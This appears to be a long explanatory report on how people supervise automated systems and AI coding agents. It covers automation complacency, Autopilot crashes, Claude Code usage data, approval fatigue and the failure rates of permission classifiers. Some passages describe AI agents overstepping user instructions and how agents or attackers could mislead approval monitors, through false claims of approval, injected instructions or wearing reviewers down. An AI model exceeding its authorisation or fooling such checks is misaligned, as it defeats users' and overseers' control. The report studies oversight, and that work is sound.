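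The experiment shows that opacity grew with autonomy, but not that a better display would have reduced the problems this caused, because the agent did not provide more information at any of the four levels. Directability also changed, since the researchers removed the detailed commands as they added the general ones, and at level 4 the student could only tell the agent to achieve the goal. A student who preferred level 3 may have missed either knowing what the agent was doing or being able to tell it what to do.

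An experiment could separate the effects of observability and directability by keeping the agent at level 4 and adding one feature at a time. In one version, the screen would show which colour the agent was going for. In another, the student would also have a command to change it. If the first version stopped the two players from fetching the same colour, observability would be enough. If only the second did, the students would need directability too.

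### Giving people more information in the same game

Two other experiments in Blocks World for Teams come closer to testing whether making agents easier to observe helps, because they varied what the agents communicated. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, had 16 people each play two rounds with an agent that announced what it saw and did. In one round, the agent also gave the purpose of each action, for instance that it was going to a room to look for an orange block.

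Li and colleagues made the task harder to do alone by making the blue blocks so heavy that one player had to hold the door while another carried the block out. Twelve people each played three rounds with two software agents, and the amount of information varied.

| Experiment | What people learned about the agents | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues | Actions and observations | 593 seconds |
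| | Actions, observations and purposes | 596 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Deliveries only | 283 seconds |
| | Only information that affected the person's own goals | 262 seconds |
| | Everything the agents shared | 295 seconds |

In the experiment by Harbers and colleagues, explanations made no detectable difference to speed (p = 0.95), but ratings of the statement "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" rose from 5.1 to 6.1 out of 7. Ten of the 16 people thought the agent gave too little information without explanations, while 15 were satisfied with the amount when it explained itself. People did not report a reliably better understanding of the agent's reasons, even though the explanations gave those reasons.

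This is not strong evidence against observability. The comparison agent already announced its actions and observations, so people could often guess why it was going to a room. It also adjusted to their messages, which the agent in the four-level experiment did not do. Harbers and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, or that reading the explanations took as much time as they saved. Judging from the spread of results, explanations could have saved or added about a minute without the experiment detecting it.

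Li and colleagues got clearer results with a more demanding task. People finished fastest when they received only the information that affected their own goals, and slowest when they received everything. The difference, about 34 seconds, was statistically significant. People were also about 22 seconds faster with selective information than with almost none, but this difference was not significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for Johnson and colleagues' warning about too much information than for the benefit of having some.

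Teams made up only of software agents give a clearer idea of which information is useful. Over 360 simulated games, Li and colleagues found that teams gained much more when agents shared their current goals than when they shared what they knew about the rooms. Using the same game, Singh, Sonenberg and Miller found that sharing intentions helped most when the agents' tasks depended heavily on one another, while sharing knowledge of the world helped more when they did not. But software agents don't get tired of reading messages, so designers can't use these results to judge how much information a person could take in.

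Neither experiment with people varied the agent's autonomy. The experiments can suggest how to make an agent easier to work with, but they don't show that people get better results from a more autonomous agent when they can see more of what it is doing. Testing that would require at least two levels of autonomy, each with and without the extra information. If observability makes autonomy more useful, the information should help more at the higher level.

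### One scale or two

Johnson and colleagues ranked their four levels partly by using a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea machines. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help and leaves every decision to the person, to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Each step up gives the machine more to do and the person less control.

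In a well-known version of the scale, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, the computer also tells the person less as its autonomy increases. At level 7 of 10, the computer acts and then must inform the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person. The scale was meant to describe machines, but a designer who used it as a plan would make machines less observable as they became more autonomous, whereas Woods and Sarter recommend making them more observable.

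In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed replacing the single scale with two, one for computer automation and one for human control. An airbag is highly automated and gives its user no control at the moment it fires. A piano gives the player a lot of control with almost no automation. A digital camera can have plenty of both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change the settings. Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

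These axes differ from self-sufficiency and self-directedness, the two senses of autonomy that Bradshaw and colleagues plot against each other. A camera that sets its own exposure until the photographer objects is somewhat self-directed, but the photographer is still in control.

The single scale still describes some individual decisions fairly well. Either the agent chooses the next colour or the person does, and nobody has time to review the decision to deploy an airbag. Shneiderman's combination is possible because most tasks contain many decisions, and people don't want to make all of them. At level 3 in the block game, the agent took over the search and left the choice of colour to the student. At level 4 it also chose the colour, and the student couldn't see or change that choice. Letting the student do both would have given them much more control without making the game less automated.

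Control of this kind is of little use without observability. The crew with the fuel leak could have disconnected their autopilot at any time, but they saw no reason to until the flight engineer mentioned the fuel gauge. A designer who judged human control only by the switches within reach would have overestimated how much the crew had.

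## Why human supervision weakens as machines act more on their own

Making a machine easier to observe helps only if someone is watching it. The less often a supervisor has to step in, the less reason they have to watch the machine and the less practice they get at doing its job. A good display can therefore go unread, or the person reading it may no longer know what to do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

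Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the classic version of this argument, about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers may consider operators unreliable and automate whatever they can, but this leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

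Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments, writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace this watch, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Better displays don't solve this problem. A screen can show the correct range for each reading, but operators won't watch it if the computer rarely fails. If the computer can work out the correct range, it might as well check the reading too. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as the autopilot that Norman describes did.

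Operators who only watch also lose their skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but after years of watching may make it swing above and below the target, as a novice does. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Operators also have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

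Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

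Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators need to step in least often.

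Supervision is hardest when a computer makes decisions faster than a person could, or from more data. The operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if a plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement to follow when the two disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task". If people must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

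People can supervise some jobs they could not do themselves, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A dispatcher who could not plan efficient routes for 50 delivery vans can still see that one route crosses a closed bridge. But this only works for mistakes that show up in the result, and only if there is time to correct them.

Bainbridge also speculates that operators might learn less about a plant from a display they can read without effort, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. Such a display would help operators react quickly in familiar situations but might leave them less prepared for unfamiliar ones.

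### Attention to a system that never changes

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how well people catch an automatic monitor's failures. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while the monitor watched four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute period. The monitor corrected some, and the participants had to spot the rest. They knew the monitor was not completely reliable, but the researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

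For one group, the monitor's reliability stayed the same. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of this group and nine for the other half. For a second group, the monitor's reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ reliably. After that, people whose monitor varied were consistently better at spotting the malfunctions it missed. After 40 minutes they were catching over 80% of these, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the monitor off, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

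The constant group showed no detectable difference whether the monitor missed two or seven malfunctions every ten minutes. This doesn't fit the simple idea that people stop looking because failures are rare. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the main result from work by Langer, reasoning that people who meet a consistent machine form an early opinion of it and stop revising it.

Even the better monitor failed about once every five minutes, far more often than anyone would accept in an aircraft. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with monitors that are over 99% reliable, but they did not test one.

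A later paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, describes two experiments with 40 people. The gap between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. People detected failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task, so they were able to see the failures but gave the gauges too little attention when they had other work. That may even have been a sensible choice, given a reliable monitor and two demanding tasks.

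Attention seems to fade much faster than skill. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and then took it back. Afterwards they reported noticing only 50% of the computer's small lapses in steering, 40% in watching gauges and 25% in managing fuel. Yet their own performance showed no lasting loss when they resumed the task. This is encouraging for Bainbridge's idea of regular practice by hand, but ten minutes is too short to show what happens to skills that people don't use for years.

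### The lumberjack pattern

If supervisors lose attention and practice as machines take over more of the work, greater automation should help more while it works and do more harm when it fails. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares this to how taller trees fall harder.

In this research, the degree of automation depends on how much of a person's thinking and action a system replaces, and on whether it only assesses a situation or also decides what to do. Wickens's example is an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. The least automated version shows all nearby aircraft, and a more automated one shows only the greatest threat. A still more automated version suggests climbing or turning left, and at the highest degree the aid decides on a climb and may carry it out.

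The main evidence comes from Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, who published a meta-analysis of 18 studies in 2014. Within each study, they ranked the versions of a system by degree of automation and by people's scores, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that scores always rose as automation increased, and −1 means that they always fell.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
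|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All but the workload result were statistically significant. The trade-off was sharpest in six studies comparing systems that only informed people with systems that also chose or recommended an action. In these studies, the correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. At most three of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is fragile. The method measures how consistently results moved in one direction, but not how large the changes were.

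An experiment Wickens describes shows this pattern in people controlling a simulated robotic arm. They moved the arm entirely by hand, by hand with a line on the screen to guide them, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with automation that worked perfectly. On the seventh run of the experiment itself, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The warning that the arm was too close to a hazard also failed.

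People with the autopilot did best on the normal runs and worst on the seventh run. Those with only the line did better than people without help on normal runs, and their performance dropped only a little when the line was wrong. One explanation is that people who steer must keep watching where the arm is going. Wickens adds that people remember an action better when they chose it than when they watched it.

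A more automated system can be safer overall even if its operators are slow to take over when it fails. Suppose the system prevents 20 routine accidents a year but slow takeovers cause three new ones, for a net reduction of 17. If each new accident were ten times as harmful as a routine one, the system would do more harm than it prevents.

### Whether the pattern holds for professionals

Most of the 18 studies tested students on simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four that did not use students. With more automation, routine performance was better in one study, worse in another and not reliably different in the other two. Only one of the four measured how people coped after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. These results give little support for the pattern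 in complex work, but they are too few to rule it out.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator as they carried out procedures with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the lumberjack pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

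Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack pattern, which concerns what happens when the assistant itself fails. In the experiment, a valve stuck open while the computer that helped crews with procedures kept working. A more capable assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve.

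They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators rated how important various readings were but did not report what the readings showed. The experiment had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance. The crews did rate themselves as less involved with more automation, consistent with the pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios to address the objection about sample size, and still found no effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70).

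The objection about the valve is the most important. The experiment is good evidence that more automation doesn't necessarily make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it provides little evidence about what they would do if the automation gave them wrong instructions. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is still open for real workplaces.

### A display that softened the fall

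Wickens's talk also describes research by Fitri Trapsilawati on whether transparency can reduce the harm caused by a failure. All 48 participants had air traffic control experience. An automated aid suggested how to keep aircraft apart, such as by telling one to climb. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third aircraft.

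Half the participants had only the usual radar screen, which shows traffic from above. The other half also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes and the recommended path. Participants without the side view did much worse the first time the aid failed than when it was right. The side view greatly reduced this drop. It also improved situation awareness and slightly improved routine performance.

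This is the most direct evidence here that a display can protect people from the effects of relying on automation. The side view showed the facts the aid had to deal with, so participants could see the third aircraft without knowing how the aid had reached its advice. Participants also decided whether to accept each suggestion, which gave them a regular reason to look. The result might not carry over to a system that acts without asking, or to one that has worked perfectly for a year. The research also didn't test what happens when less automated aids fail, so we can't tell whether the display removed the extra harm caused by more automation.

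### Drivers who did not take over

Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in a similar position to Bainbridge's operators. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

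The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated several crashes of this kind. In May 2016, a Tesla hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver had used the car's Autopilot system for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The NTSB concluded that the driver could have seen the lorry early enough to prevent the crash.

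In March 2018, another Tesla left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. The car gave no warning of the barrier, and the driver neither braked nor steered away. The NTSB attributed this lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a phone game.

The instrument panels in both cars showed that Autopilot was on, so the drivers could tell that the car was steering, but not that it had failed to respond to a lorry or was heading for a barrier. A better display might have shown this, but the lorry and the barrier were also visible through the windscreen, and a driver who wasn't looking at the road might not have looked at the display either.

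Requiring drivers to touch the wheel did not solve the problem. In the Mountain View crash, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not for the final six. A driver can hold the wheel while paying attention to something else, just as operators can write down numbers without noticing them. These investigations explain how supervision failed in particular crashes, but not how often it fails or how many crashes the automation prevented.

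### How much one person can read

A supervisor of several AI agents may have too much to read even with perfect attention. Suppose ten agents each write 6,000 words of logs an hour, and one person reads 200 words a minute for 45 minutes of each hour. The person reads 9,000 of the 60,000 words, or 15%. If they pick passages at random and recognise 80% of the problems they see, they will catch about 12% of all problems. Doubling the number of agents halves this figure. These numbers are invented, but the share a person can read falls as agents write more.

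A program could summarise the hour's logs in 1,200 words, which the person could read in six minutes. If the summary included 90% of the problems and the person still recognised 80% of those, they would catch 72% of all the problems. They would also have 39 minutes left for other work.

A summary may leave out the same kind of problem every time, and someone who reads only summaries would then never find it. Someone who reads random passages of the original logs, with a 12% chance of catching each occurrence, would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 20 occurrences. It therefore makes sense to read the summary and use some of the time saved to read random passages of the logs.

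An automated monitor can check every action and, unlike a person reading logs afterwards, may be able to stop a harmful one before it takes effect. But checking false alarms can use up the time it saves. Suppose the ten agents take 2,000 actions an hour, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The person will get about 20 false alarms an hour and a real one roughly every five and a half hours, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the person will spend about 40 minutes of every hour checking them.

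After a few days of this, the person may start dismissing alarms without reading them, just as people can approve agents' requests out of habit. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but would probably let more harmful actions through. Someone must also find out if the monitor stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms. Engineers can regularly test it on recorded actions they already know are harmful, so nobody has to watch it and wait for a real failure.

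## How people extend autonomy to AI agents in practice

Coding agents produce detailed records of how closely people choose to supervise a machine. These programs use an AI model to write software, changing files and running commands on the user's computer. Users can approve each action before it happens or turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent in either case.

### Anthropic's study of its coding agent

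Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of sessions in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Anthropic counted how often users switched on full automatic approval and how often they interrupted the agent. It also timed each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. To protect privacy, nobody at the company read the sessions. Its AI model, Claude, sorted them by task difficulty and reasons for stopping.

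| Measure | Starting point | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, among users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, among users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, among more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

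The last row covers only about one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Anthropic warns that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments and that some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

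Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. The news site The Decoder gave the rise in interruptions less weight, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

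### Other explanations for the pattern

As Anthropic acknowledges, default settings could explain part of the change. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed a setting. Someone who wanted automatic approval from the first day would have looked cautious until they found the setting.

The rise in interruptions may also follow from the rise in automatic approval. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic, and that neither rate changes with experience. Users will then interrupt 5% of turns if 20% of sessions use automatic approval, and 9% if 40% do. These rates are invented, but interruptions could nearly double in this way without anyone watching more closely.

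Longer turns would have a similar effect. If turns averaged five actions for new users and ten for experienced users, interruption rates of 5% and 9% of turns would equal 1 and 0.9 interruptions per 100 actions, respectively. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions meant averaging about five a day. These users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run, and many people who distrusted it had presumably stopped using it. Because the published curves pool all the accounts at each stage, they don't show how much any individual changed.

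Better models are another possible explanation, since a user's 750th session usually involved a newer model than their first. Anthropic argues that they aren't the whole explanation because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new release. But better models could still produce a smooth curve, because it is a seven-day average and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. The length of turns is also weak evidence about whether better models affected automatic approval.

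These explanations are compatible with Anthropic's. The records are good evidence that heavy users supervise differently from new ones, but weak evidence about why.

### Whether the agent deserved the freedom

The February study did not measure how reliable the agent was on the tasks where people left it alone, so it can't show whether their trust was calibrated. In the data, someone who left a reliable agent alone would look the same as someone who left an unreliable one alone and got lucky.

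Anthropic suggests that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted well under an hour. But METR's figure is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person, and a 50% chance of success is a poor reason to leave it unattended if failure would have serious consequences.

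Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. At this one company, the agent's autonomy therefore increased along with its capability, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

The reasons for interrupting don't reveal much about errors either. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Nobody counted the mistakes that passed without an interruption.

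It is also unclear how much experienced users were watching. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites interview findings that experienced developers rarely monitored agents while the agents were working. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work together with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing the result afterwards. Researchers who counted only approvals and interruptions might be unable to tell a developer who reads every line of the finished code from one who reads none of it.

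Later data show slightly more about whether users give agents autonomy where it is warranted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice at the task and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better, after adjustment for the kind and value of the work.

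The people whose instructions led to the most independent work also tended to get better results. They may have known when to let the agent continue, or they may just have given clearer instructions. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

### Approval fatigue

People may switch to automatic approval because they are tired of being asked. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them, resembles the complacency that earlier experiments found in people watching reliable automation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. The company's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

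Most commands are probably harmless, so people could have a high acceptance rate even if they read every request. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time.

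About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in the session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the difference, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

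By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Irritation with the requests may explain this as much as trust in the agent does.

Users are much more willing to object to plans, and reject 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans are easier to understand than individual commands, and rejecting one early avoids wasted work. But people may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch.

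Attackers could exploit approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Letting a program grant permission

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, takes over most of the approvals. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project's folder. For everything else, such as running a command or contacting a website, the classifier assesses how much harm the action could do and whether the user authorised it.

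The classifier works in two stages. It first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

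Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

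The 17% miss rate is the most realistic estimate of the risk, because it comes from real sessions in which the agent exceeded its instructions. It is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

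*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that LLM-based permission checkers do better when the limits of the user's permission are explicit.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might mislead the classifier by writing something like "the user already approved this." It also withholds the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, because these may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions, just as human operators made worse decisions with some of the fuller displays.

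Leaving information out makes some actions harder to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't detect whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it. Other companies give their checkers more information. The checker in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read shortened results of the agent's earlier actions and look things up itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, lets its checker open files, because the safety of running a script depends on what the script contains.

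Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 4% includes actions that the checker was right to block, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% counts only ordinary actions blocked by mistake, so the two figures aren't comparable. Gomes and McPeak describe tests on 6,122 examples from the company's own work and on invented dangerous cases, but they don't say how many dangerous actions the checker missed.

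OpenAI likewise reports that its checker approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it in a sample of the company's own use, which shows how rarely it interferes with work. OpenAI tested the checker's safety on partly synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic.

Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands that human testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers had rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so combining auto mode with the testers' decisions would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

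These results don't show that auto mode is as good as a careful expert. Anthropic originally warned that it could not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and in August 2026 it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But it had also concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as the average user, and it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans. New users now start with automatic approval, which people previously had to choose and chose more often as they gained experience. Later figures for automatic approval will therefore be even weaker evidence of trust.

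### What people notice when they supervise an agent

Usage records rarely show whether a person's judgement was right, but in controlled experiments researchers know which plans and results are wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

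The table shows the results for people who could only watch. The figures for trust in flawed plans are derived from the share of people who distrusted those plans.

| Task | Quality of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
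| Setting alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, so they barely distinguished between them. The plan for the currency exchanges put both transactions into one step. It looked reasonable, and nine in ten people trusted it, but the agent carried out only one of the transactions.

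A good plan did not reliably lead to a good result. The plan for Japan was sound, yet the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. But a flawed plan often led to a correct payment, so trusting it was less of a mistake than the researchers' measure implies. *Waypoint* describes developers who treated an agreed plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and so reviewed the code less. The findings of He et al. suggest that this is risky.

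Taking part did not improve calibration. People who could edit the plans judged them correctly about half the time, the same as everyone else, and being able to correct the agent did not help people judge its results. But when people could correct the agent as it worked, it got the Japan trip right about 23% of the time instead of 6%. Editing the plan for the alarms made things worse, because the plan was already correct. Directability can therefore improve results without improving the calibration of trust, and it also lets people introduce errors.

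He et al. used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. Newer agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but they also write more convincing plans, so the remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they have a record of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent that displays a log of its steps with screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

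A second study compared three summaries of the log. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price.

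The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, and compared it with the ordinary log. Twelve people used both. When they found an error, they did so faster with the new display (230 seconds on average, compared with 271). But the reported averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Their average confidence in the answers they wrongly accepted rose from 3.6 out of 7 with the log to 4.8 with the new display, though with so few participants, the size of this increase is very uncertain.

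The extra confidence may have come partly from the display, which showed a green tick for any requirement the agent reported as met in its log, even if the report was false.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

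| How people gave permission | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to them | 10 | 54% |
| They set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action | 10.9 | 40% |

The AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. A monitor that detects every problem but leaves the decision to a person is limited by that person's judgement.

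Rules written in advance might have prevented this, but people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Yet people in all three groups reported a high degree of control. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected and less inclined to look closely, although Yan did not test this.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people approved the assistant's call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Yan's results are therefore better evidence of how rarely people enforce the limits of a task than of how often they accept real harm.

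### Whether to require approval of every action

In its February study, Anthropic advised against rules that would make people approve everything an agent does, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommended asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells agents that are more useful when they run longer.

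The February data show that experienced users stop approving actions one by one. This is weak evidence that such approval adds little protection, because people also give up useful precautions that are tedious. The test with planted commands is much better evidence. If people reject only about one dangerous command in 20 after seeing 50 requests, a rule that produces hundreds of requests a day will add little protection.

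Yan's participants did much better, and those who were asked to approve each action blocked the most overreach. They saw only 18 requests, each in plain language. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but approval probably works better when requests are few and easy to understand.

A narrower rule could require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took in other companies' software appeared irreversible. Someone reviewing only those would see one request for every 125 actions, and might still read each one at the end of the day. However, software would have to identify these actions, and the reviewer would never see the ones it missed.

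## Whether an AI agent's account of its own work is accurate

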